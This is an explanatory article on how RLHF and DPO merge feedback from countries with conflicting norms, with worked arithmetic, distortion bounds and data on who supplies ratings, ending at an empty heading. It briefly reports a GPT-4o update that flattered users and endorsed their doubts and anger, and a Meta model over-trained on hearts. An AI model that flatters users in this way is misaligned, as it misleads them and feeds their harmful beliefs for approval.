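# Training one AI model on feedback from countries with conflicting norms

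## How feedback from many countries becomes one model

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI is a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece. Companies train the model further to answer questions, partly by using human feedback. People rate answers or choose between them, and the company adjusts the model to make the answers they preferred more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually produces a single model for every country where the company does business. The people who give feedback also live in many countries and sometimes want opposite answers to the same question.

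RLHF is only one part of training an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook Lambert still updates, also lists imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Teaching an assistant what to tell a family about a dying relative depends largely on human feedback, because the question has no answer key.

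### From a click to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used Love Reactions, the hearts that users can attach to Meta AI replies they like. Users left them on only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages. The team assembled a million examples from live traffic and over-represented hearts so that they made up a tenth of the set. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the reply, and a 1 or a 0 for heart or no heart. The examples had no field for the user's country.

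The team used these examples to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Here the score was the estimated chance of a heart. To train the assistant, the team had it write four candidate replies to a prompt. A reward model scored them, and the training update made replies like the highest-scoring one more likely. On other prompts, the scores came from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, trained on expert annotators' judgements, so the assistant was not trained on hearts alone.

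Meta then tested the results on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. A version trained with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and one with three times that weight received 28% more. The tone became more positive and bubbly for everyone who used the new version, whether or not they had ever pressed a heart. When the training was pushed too far, it produced replies that ended with "Bye! Sending Love!"

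OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT added a reward signal based on those ratings. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI says this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A rating's influence therefore depends heavily on how much weight the company gives it relative to other signals. Lambert notes that companies may use such ratings only to compare finished models, in which case the ratings don't affect training.

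### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

A heart concerns one reply. Much of the research, and much of the paid annotation work, uses comparisons instead: a person sees two responses to a prompt and picks one. To turn picks into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. In the form that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give it, the probability that a person picks response a over response b is

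P(a over b) = σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here u(a) is the utility of response a to that person, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The steepness β sets how reliably people choose the response they value more. With β at 10, a response that leads by 0.1 in utility wins 73% of comparisons, but with β at 1 it wins only 52%. The curve also flattens at the top. With β at 10, leads of 0.5 and 1 both win more than 99% of comparisons, so people's choices barely distinguish a firm preference from an overwhelming one.

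The reward model has to recover something like u from the picks, because nobody observes u. For each recorded comparison, training computes the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward model's score, and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss. The loss is large when the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

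This procedure makes sense if all the annotators share one set of utilities and differ only by random errors. When they don't, it still returns one score per response. Gölz and colleagues describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's picks at once. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that the fitting then goes beyond estimation and combines preferences, much as a voting rule does, though nobody has openly chosen the rule.

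### Training the policy

The assistant, regarded as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, is the policy. The last stage of training changes those probabilities to raise

average score − λ × KL(new policy, starting policy).

The second term is the KL penalty, and λ is its weight. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it was trained on, so a policy that produces very different text will be optimized for meaningless scores. Without the penalty, the policy also tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

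In the ideal case the problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/λ). If two responses start out equally likely and one scores 0.2 higher, the higher-scoring response ends up with 55% of the probability when λ = 1 and 98% when λ = 0.05. Halpern and colleagues warn that, in this way, a small error in combining people's preferences can look harmless in the scores but become large in the policy.

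Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO inverts that solution to write each score as λ times the logarithm of the ratio of new probability to old, then puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss. Gölz and colleagues treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent in their analysis, so dropping the reward model does not remove the mythical user.

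### What counts as a norm conflict

A norm conflict occurs when two populations want incompatible responses to the same prompt, and would still want them if they shared a language and knew the same facts. A lot of the variation in pooled feedback, the single dataset of everyone's ratings and choices, doesn't come from norm conflicts.

Some differences in feedback between countries come from language. A user in Tallinn who asks in Estonian and receives English will rate the reply badly, and replying in Estonian satisfies her without making replies worse for anyone else. Other differences come from facts that vary by country. When users ask which number to dial for an ambulance, Germans want 112 and Americans want 911, and neither group disputes the other's number.

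Much of the disagreement in feedback is a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. Annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted samples of these disagreements by hand and found that length played a part in 38% and 44% of them. In one pair, responses of 356 and 53 words addressed whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. A preference for short answers is a taste rather than a norm, because people who have it seldom think it wrong for a stranger to receive a long one, though the line between taste and norms is not sharp. Disputes over safety, such as whether to describe acceptable ways of physically disciplining a pet, come closer to norms. They figured in 16% of the sampled disagreements in one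 dataset and none in the other.

Those counts concern individual annotators, not countries, and the distinction matters for training. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn, and differences between individuals from differences between groups. A norm conflict between countries is a systematic difference between groups, so a reward model could in principle learn it if there were some way to identify which group gave each piece of feedback.

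Legal conflicts need separate treatment because a statute binds a company regardless of the ratings. Thai law punishes insults to the king, so a satirical poem about him creates a legal problem in Thailand even if many Thai users would enjoy it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, does not let localization override any rule above the lowest tier, the "guidelines", except to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) lists local laws separately from cultural norms among the things to adapt to. It also promises that ChatGPT will tell users, in each response, when something was removed to meet legal requirements.

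### When a conflict forces a compromise

For each input, a policy assigns one set of probabilities to the possible answers. The input consists of the question, the earlier conversation, and any instructions or user profile that the company inserts. If any of this reveals the user's country, the policy can recommend one thing in one country and the opposite in another, so both populations get what they want. It has to compromise only when inputs from the two countries look the same.

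Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but does not reach the reward model. They give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admission. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The chatbot could have served both groups if the training data had recorded income and the chatbot had access to each student's income when answering. Similarly, information about a user's country has to be available both when the company learns from the feedback and when the assistant answers.

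Real inputs often give only a hint of the user's country. A question in Mandarin, for example, may come from Nanjing or Vancouver. Hiding who gave the feedback also makes it harder to find a good compromise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the best single policy for several types of user is the one trained on the average of their rewards, and that finding it requires extra information about the annotators.

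### The grandmother's diagnosis

Suppose a user asks whether a doctor should tell their grandmother that her cancer is terminal. Response D says that the doctor should tell her, while Response F says that the family should decide.

Doctors in different countries disclose serious diagnoses differently. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*, report that physicians in Western health systems typically inform the patient directly, while those in China and several other Asian countries more readily tell the family and let them decide what to do next. *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) cites a study of how 109 physicians communicated a leukaemia diagnosis. Those in the United States more often stated it outright, while those in Argentina, Brazil and India more often revealed it gradually or spoke to a relative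 first. The gap can be smaller, as in a survey of oncologists summarized in *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, where 16.3% of the Japanese respondents and 6.9% of the American ones tended to defer disclosure to the family.

People in the same country also disagree. Of 190 medical staff in a Nanjing study that Hu and colleagues cite, 70.5% supported telling patients directly, yet 72.1% in practice left the decision to the family. A meta-analysis found that 89.6% of Chinese cancer patients wanted to know their diagnosis, while half of family members chose to conceal it. One relative whom Hu's team interviewed described an eldest uncle who "held the final say" and was firmly against telling Grandma. The feedback therefore depends on which family member gives it. The grandchild types this question into an assistant and rates the reply, so the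 grandmother's wishes enter the data only if the grandchild happens to share them.

For the arithmetic in later sections, two imaginary countries stand in for all this:

| | Share of comparisons | Utility of D | Utility of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Country B | 40% | 0 | 1 |

Country A mildly prefers D, and Country B strongly prefers F. The steepness β is 10 in both. Users in both countries ask in the same words, and nothing in the input shows where they live. All the numbers are invented. The set-up leaves out intermediate replies, such as advice to ask the grandmother how much she wants to know, and treats everyone within a country as alike.

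### Four arrangements

A company facing this conflict can act at different points in the system, and it can combine these approaches:

- Global averaging fits one reward and one policy to everyone's feedback without regard to where it came from, so the conflict gets settled inside the shared reward model and the shared weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The feedback need not sit in one place for this, since under federated learning it stays in each country and only model updates or scores travel.
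- Regional fine-tuning takes a shared base model and trains it further into a separate version for each country or region, which puts the difference into the weights of each version.
- A personalization layer adapts one shared system to the particular user or group, and it can act at several points, among which Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, lists learned user profiles, small add-on sets of weights, user-specific reward models, and notes about the user placed in the model's input.
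- A per-market guardrail leaves the weights alone and applies a filter, an instruction or a block around the model in certain countries only.

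## Whose feedback is in the pool, and how far countries disagree

In the grandmother example, Country A supplies 60% of the comparisons, but it doesn't necessarily have 60% of the people. Pooled feedback comes from paid raters and from ordinary users who tap a heart or thumb icon while doing something else. A country's share depends on where the AI company hires raters, how much people in that country use the product, and whether the company is allowed to keep their data.

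### Paid raters

Companies rarely disclose where their raters live. One exception is an Anthropic model tested in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), whose human feedback came mainly from North Americans, mostly in English. The number of raters can also be very small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public Anthropic dataset holds 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons.

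Zhang's team, most of them at Meta, tried to recruit more widely for a dataset called Community Alignment. They hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But the instructions were in English, and raters had to explain their choices in English so that auditors could check them, which excluded anyone who doesn't know English. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Meta ran a second round of hiring to fill the gaps and then selected subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it could not balance them by education.

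Hiring raters in more countries also adds little variety in norms if the raters have to apply somebody else's. Companies often give raters a rubric that defines a good answer, and a rater in Lagos who applies a rubric from California adds mostly Californian norms to the pool. Meta took a less common approach with the Community Alignment raters, telling them to ignore what the company might value and go by their own opinions.

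### Users, country by country

The newest official figures measure use rather than ratings, so they are only a rough guide to whose feedback a company has. According to Anthropic's *Geography*, the United States accounted for 21.6% of the use of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in 2025. About 4% of the world's people live there. India came second, and Anthropic's *India brief* puts its share at 5.8% in November 2025, although more than a sixth of the world's people are Indian.

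Anthropic also divides each country's share of use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a result of 1 means that the two shares match. In September 2025 it reported 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, and found that use rises with income. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of per-capita use, up from 45%.

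ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and OpenAI sees the gap in use between countries closing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the company's first release of country-by-country data, reports that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania than elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in its ranking of countries by messages per person. The map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, also ranks countries by messages per person. These rankings show which countries have overtaken others, but not whether the top country sends twice or fifty times as many messages per person as the bottom one.

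### People whose conversations never reach training

A company collects no user feedback from countries where it doesn't offer its product. In February 2026 OpenAI listed Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries where it does not operate. About 1.7 billion people live in them. Some reach ChatGPT through a foreign connection, and their ratings then probably appear to come from another country.

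A company's terms exclude more people from the pool. OpenAI has said since 2023 that by default it does not train on business customers' data, and it lets individual users opt out. It also leaves people who have opted out of training, and those who give an age under 18, out of its usage statistics. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would ask people with consumer accounts to choose whether it could train on their conversations, and it exempted business, government and education accounts. If Germans refuse training more often than Brazilians do, German norms will count for less in the pool even when both countries use the assistant equally.

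Privacy law can temporarily remove a whole country from the feedback pool. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta postponed its plan to train on Europeans' public posts, and training began only in May 2025. EU law also gives people a right to object when a company relies on its own "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using their data, as Meta does. People who object probably care more about privacy than their neighbours do, so training without their data would understate how much people in that country dislike intrusive answers.

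### Equal populations, unequal influence

These effects multiply. Suppose two countries have 50 million adults each and that, as with the hearts on Meta AI, users rate one message in a thousand:

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50 million | 50 million |
| Users | 20 million | 8 million |
| Messages per user per month | 100 | 50 |
| Share of messages the company may train on | 80% | 40% |
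| Ratings that reach the pool each month | 1.6 million | 160,000 |

These numbers are invented. The countries differ by at most a factor of 2.5 in any row, but Country X ends up with ten times as many ratings, or 91% of the total. In practice, differences in use alone can create a gap this large. By Anthropic's index, Canada uses Claude almost eleven times as much per working-age person as India does. A ratio of 1.5 is enough to produce the 60/40 split in the grandmother example.

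A company that stores the country with each rating can correct for this by counting every rating from Country Y ten times. That fixes Country Y's share of the total, but a few people's ratings then represent the whole country, and those people are not typical. Chatbot users skew young, so the raters probably don't include an eldest uncle who decides what the family tells Grandma. In India, users aged 18 to 34 send about 80% of consumer ChatGPT messages, according to Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026). Looking beyond India, *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an OECD.AI analysis of web traffic, finds that people under 35 still make up more than half of chatbot users in 2026.

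People who give more feedback have more influence on the model. Search Engine Journal reports an analysis in which people who had been on ChatGPT for six months sent about 50% more messages a day. If they rate the same fraction of replies as newcomers do, they have one and a half times the influence. Among Community Alignment's paid raters, too, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Even a very broad consultation can leave people out. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on interviews in 159 countries and 70 languages, but Anthropic interviewed only people who already used Claude and accepted an invitation.

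### What people in different countries ask for

How much a lopsided pool matters depends on how far countries disagree. The usual starting point for measuring that disagreement is PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They collected data from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited census-matched samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. Everyone took part in English.

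Each participant was asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 68,371 ratings.

Model rankings and conversation topics varied by region. Llama-7b fell seven places in the ranking when Kirk's team counted only participants in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places when the team counted only those in Africa. Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region. But the rankings also moved a lot when the team drew random groups of 100 people, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. People within a single country also disagreed a lot. The model Americans liked best was their favourite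 only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

A ranking of models is also an indirect measure of norms. People rated refusals lower and longer answers higher, and these preferences have little to do with their views on questions such as how families should treat the dying.

GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from Durmus and colleagues, bears more directly on norms but contains no ratings of AI replies. It holds 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Durmus and colleagues report that, when asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

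Based on those percentages, if one American and one Russian are chosen at random, there is a 56% chance that exactly one of them chose the economy. For two Americans, the chance is 48%. If both countries count equally, about 19% of the variance in answers is between the countries and 81% is within them, even though the gap on this question is 42 percentage points. About 31% of people in each country said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, so there is no such gap on that question.

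Some of the variance within countries is surely noise, since people misread questions or answer carelessly. Differences between countries can also produce a norm conflict even if they account for only a small share of the variance. Most Russians chose the economy and most Americans did not, so a company that wanted to match the majority in each country would need two different answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test with ordinary chatbot requests. Before building Community Alignment, they had the polling firm YouGov survey 3,000 people in each of the same five countries, in samples matched to the national population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and picked one of four replies to each. Three of the replies reflected different values. On most prompts, these values differed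 along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

Inglehart and Welzel devised these scales because they separate countries well, but the scales hardly separated the five countries in this survey. People within each country varied widely, and the spread looked much the same in all five. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the prompts were too mundane. The original scales use questions about God, abortion, homosexuality and national pride, while the prompts in the new survey were about wedding toasts and productivity tips. That explanation fits the wide gap between Americans and Russians over democracy and the economy, but not the finding that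 equal shares of both condemn sex between unmarried adults.

The collection method may also have hidden some disagreement. Meta excluded physical health and politics from the prompts it wrote in advance for Community Alignment, so a question like the one about the grandmother could enter only if a rater thought of it. Raters also could choose only from the replies they were shown. When the team drew four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional reply only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Asking a single model for four replies with diverse values raised that to 60%, and Community Alignment uses this method for its 233,319 comparisons.

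*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, May 2026), a successor to PRISM, brought back 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, for a blind comparison of four models. One model had been trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also been trained on each returning participant's own ratings. Participants preferred both to an off-the-shelf model, but the individual version did only marginally better than the pooled one. Perhaps people around the world mostly want the same things from a chatbot, or perhaps PRISM's median of 19 comparisons per person is too few to learn what an individual wants. The experiment tested adapting a model to individuals, so it doesn't show what adapting to countries would add.

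*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher estimate of disagreement: between a third and a half of PRISM comparisons from seven countries contradicted a general-purpose reward model. The study left out British and American participants, so it is hard to tell whether the disagreement reflects national differences or a reward model that predicts everyone's preferences poorly.

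### Is the country the right unit?

With so much variation inside countries, sorting feedback by country may protect the wrong groups. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 100 Americans, with each panel choosing one model for everyone. Compared with representative panels, all-white panels tended to choose models that the US sample as a whole rated higher but that left non-white participants worse off. Judged by the national average, this would have counted as an improvement. Diasporas are also hard to sort. A Turkish family in Berlin adds its ratings to Germany's total, but sorting by language instead would group it with people in Ankara whose views it may not share.

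The case for grouping feedback by country is mostly practical. Laws apply within national borders, and companies launch and withdraw products country by country. A company can usually infer a user's country from the connection or the payment card, whereas EU law treats religion and ethnicity as sensitive data. Surveys also come sorted by country, which makes country the easy choice for researchers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in GlobalOpinionQA as a single group. Durmus and colleagues concede that their national averages hide significant variation.

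This reply is strong for legal conflicts but much weaker for norms. Counting China as a single vote for Response F would hide the disagreement among the medical staff in Nanjing. Dividing countries into smaller groups would capture more of this disagreement, but soon leaves too little data per group. Community Alignment's balanced subset for Italy has 290 people, and dividing them by region, religion and age would leave some groups with only a handful of raters.

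## What a model learns from the average of conflicting preferences

In the grandmother example, global averaging produces an assistant that says about nine times in ten that the doctor should tell her, even though leaving the decision to the family has a much higher average utility.

### Solving the grandmother example

Country A's users value Response D (the doctor should tell her) at 0.6 and Response F (the family should decide) at 0.4. With the steepness β at 10, they choose D with probability σ(10 × 0.2) = σ(2) = 0.881. Country B's users value F at 1 and D at 0, so they choose D with probability σ(−10), or about once in 22,000 comparisons. Country A supplies 60% of the comparisons, so D's share of wins in the pool is

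0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.5285.

With only two responses, the reward model can match this share exactly by making σ(r(D) − r(F)) equal 0.5285. The score gap r(D) − r(F) is then ln(0.5285/0.4715) = 0.114.

If the starting policy gives D and F equal probability and the KL penalty has weight λ = 0.05, training multiplies the odds of D by e^(0.114/0.05), or about 9.8. D ends up with 91% of the probability.

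The average utility of D is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, and that of F is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.64. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, so 1 is perfect. A policy that always answers D has a distortion of 0.64/0.36 = 1.78. The trained policy, which still answers F 9% of the time, has an average utility of 0.39. Choosing by coin toss would give 0.50, so on this question the feedback made the assistant worse than before training.

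Two effects combine here: comparisons lose the intensity of people's preferences, and optimization enlarges a narrow majority.

### Comparisons lose intensity

If Country B's users preferred F by 0.5 instead of 1, D's share of the pool would rise only from 52.9% to 53.1%. If Country A's lead for D grew from 0.2 to 0.4, D's share would rise to 58.9%. Because the logistic curve flattens out as preferences get stronger, a change in a mild preference affects the pooled share much more than a change in a strong one.

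How much intensity survives depends on β. D has the higher average utility only if Country A supplies more than 83% of the comparisons, but it can win the pool with far fewer:

| Steepness β | Share of comparisons Country A needs for D to win |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 4.6 | 70% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 50 | 50% |

When β is low, people often pick the response they like less, and how often they do so shows how much they care. When β is very high, they always pick their favourite, so the pooled comparisons show only how many people prefer each response. Gölz and colleagues suggest an illustrative value of 4.6, at which people choose their least preferred response over their most preferred one 1% of the time. At that value, F would win 57% of comparisons in the 60/40 pool. The example goes wrong only because its β is above about 8, and feedback from people who choose less consistently would have produced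 a better assistant.

Losing information about how strongly people hold their preferences isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this loss hurts poorer students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, but that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Optimization enlarges a narrow majority

For the same reward gap, the trained policy would answer D 52.9% of the time at λ = 1, 76% at λ = 0.1, and 99.7% at λ = 0.02. The first figure matches D's share of the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing "preference collapse", in which strong optimization concentrates a policy on a few favoured responses and amplifies majority views.

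Raising λ would soften the effect, but the same λ usually applies to every prompt, so raising it because of the grandmother example would also weaken training on questions where everyone agrees. The result also depends on the starting policy, because training multiplies that policy's odds. If the starting policy had given D a probability of only 10%, the same feedback would have raised it to 52%.

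Some companies exaggerate the majority's share of the data before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce several raters' judgements of a pair to a single majority label and discard the split as noise. If large panels drawn 60/40 from the two countries compared D with F, D would win almost every vote, and the data would contain almost no sign of Country B's preference.

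### Borda count

When a prompt has only two possible responses, the pooled reward model prefers the one that wins most comparisons. Real prompts have many possible responses, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the model then ranks them by Borda count, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until no small change in any of them lowers the loss. For a response y, this happens when

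average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Borda count of y.

The left side is the win rate that the scores predict for y, and the right side is its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with r(y) by the same formula for every response, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. The survey traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

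Only these overall win rates have to match. One score per response usually can't reproduce every separate head-to-head result when people disagree, as a third response to the grandmother question makes clear. Let Response G advise the family to ask her how much she wants to know, and suppose that every pair of responses appears equally often:

| | Utility in A | Utility in B | Average utility | Share of comparisons won |
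|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 48.4% |
| F | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 50.7% |
| G | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 50.9% |

G now has the highest score, although neither country likes it best. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, warns that a reward fitted to many cultures can produce a rule that none of them holds. But G's average utility is far above D's, so most of the loss in the two-response case is gone. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours broad acceptability over intense support, which makes it good at finding compromises but, according to its critics, too likely to favour bland answers.

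The average can even rank another option above the majority's first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes five people choosing a colour. Three rank blue first, then red, then green, while two rank red first, then green, then blue. Red wins seven of the fifteen individual comparisons and blue wins six, so a model trained on these comparisons would lean towards red. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the two people who put blue last dislike it, which the rankings don't show.

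The result also depends on which responses raters see. In the table's example, D beats F, F beats G, and G beats D, each with 52% to 57% of comparisons. If the candidates include three paraphrases of F and one each of D and G, D comes first. With three paraphrases of D instead, G comes first, and with three of G, F does, even though raters' preferences stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a proposed correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but someone still has to decide what counts as a near-duplicate. The mix of candidates is probably not neutral, since ordinary sampling seldom produced a traditional reply in the Community Alignment team's tests.

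The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every response. Under those conditions, a response that everyone prefers to another always scores higher. A real reward model uses one set of weights to score every response, and Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that this guarantee can then fail. In a simple linear reward model, fitting the comparisons that dominate the data can put a response below one that everybody likes less.

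### Pooling two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested pooling on real language-model data. In half of an Anthropic dataset, raters had chosen the more helpful of two responses, and in the other half the more harmless. The team trained reward models on each half and on the combined data, which had no labels showing which instruction the raters had followed. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

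| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness but lost much of the caution in the harmlessness data. The two halves of the data differ in the instructions raters received, not in the raters' nationality, so the figures don't measure how much any country would lose. But they do show that pooling can resolve a conflict mostly in favour of one side even if nobody chose that outcome.

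### How bad the average can get

Gölz and colleagues study the worst case. In their model, each user has their own utilities, but β is the same for everyone. The developer can collect comparisons from unlimited numbers of users but never sees their utilities. The distortion of a training method is its highest distortion over all possible populations. For large β, the results are roughly these:

| Method | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
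|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least β/2 | at least β/2 |
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | between β and β²/4 | can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy, achieves the best possible guarantee. The exact bound is (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). At β = 4.6 the bound is 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues consider quite reasonable for a worst case. At β = 10 it is 5.0, while by their formulas the worst case for RLHF without a KL penalty is between 8 and 25.

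These are guarantees for the worst-case population, not forecasts. The 1.78 in the grandmother example is well below all of them. A method with a better guarantee also doesn't give a better answer in every case. Without a KL penalty, Nash learning would also always choose D over F, because D wins the majority of comparisons.

### Why one comparison per user is not enough

No method can do better than about β/2 because different populations can produce identical data. D would also win 52.9% of comparisons if everyone in both countries preferred it by 0.0114. D would then be the right answer for everyone, but in the original example its average utility is little more than half of F's. If each person contributes only one comparison, even unlimited data can't distinguish the two cases.

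Gölz and colleagues construct an extreme case of this. With β = 10, about 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The small group chooses the special response almost every time, and the large group chooses against it slightly more than half the time. These tendencies cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but the data are indistinguishable from coin tosses, so no method is likely to find it when there are many responses to choose from.

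Several comparisons from the same person would help, because someone who repeatedly chooses the special response probably belongs to the small group. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under mild conditions. But *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. A ranking of three also records several choices by one person, so both accounts rely on knowing which choices came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment already contain many comparisons per person, but the standard loss adds them up as if each came from a different person.

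Knowing each rater's country would solve the simplified example, because a company could measure D's lead of 0.2 in Country A separately from F's lead of 1 in Country B. Very strong preferences would still be hard to measure. At β = 10, raters choose the option they like less once in 22,000 comparisons when the lead is 1 and once in about 150 when it is 0.5, so the company has to tell these rates apart to distinguish the two leads. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another possible signal of how strong a preference is.

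### How the KL penalty makes the worst case worse

Gölz and colleagues show that the KL penalty, which holds a policy near its starting point, can make results more extreme. In their construction at β = 10, nearly everyone values response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. About one user in 2,200 values b at 1 and the other two responses at 0. The average utility of a is therefore about 220 times that of b.

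Almost all the comparisons in this construction include c. Both a and b lose to c nearly every time, so the majority's mild preference for a over b barely affects the results, and the tiny minority's votes are enough to give b the higher score. Raters hardly ever compare a with b directly, so the reward model can get that pair wrong with little effect on its overall fit.

Without a KL penalty the mistake is harmless, because c scores highest and is also the best response. But if the starting policy almost never produces c, the penalty for moving to c outweighs the gain in score, and the trained policy produces b rather than a. For a fair comparison, Gölz and colleagues measure such a policy against the best one that stays equally close to the starting policy. By that standard, the trained policy in the grandmother example has a distortion of 1.59, since the best policy at the same distance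 answers F 91% of the time.

The construction needs a large mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting policy tends to write. A company that collects comparisons on its own model's recent outputs may have little mismatch, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when there is none. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if developers can pair responses however they like. Community Alignment departs from independent random pairing by showing raters deliberately contrasting responses, but the theorem concerns the worst possible pairing scheme and is weak evidence about this one.

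### When averaging does no harm

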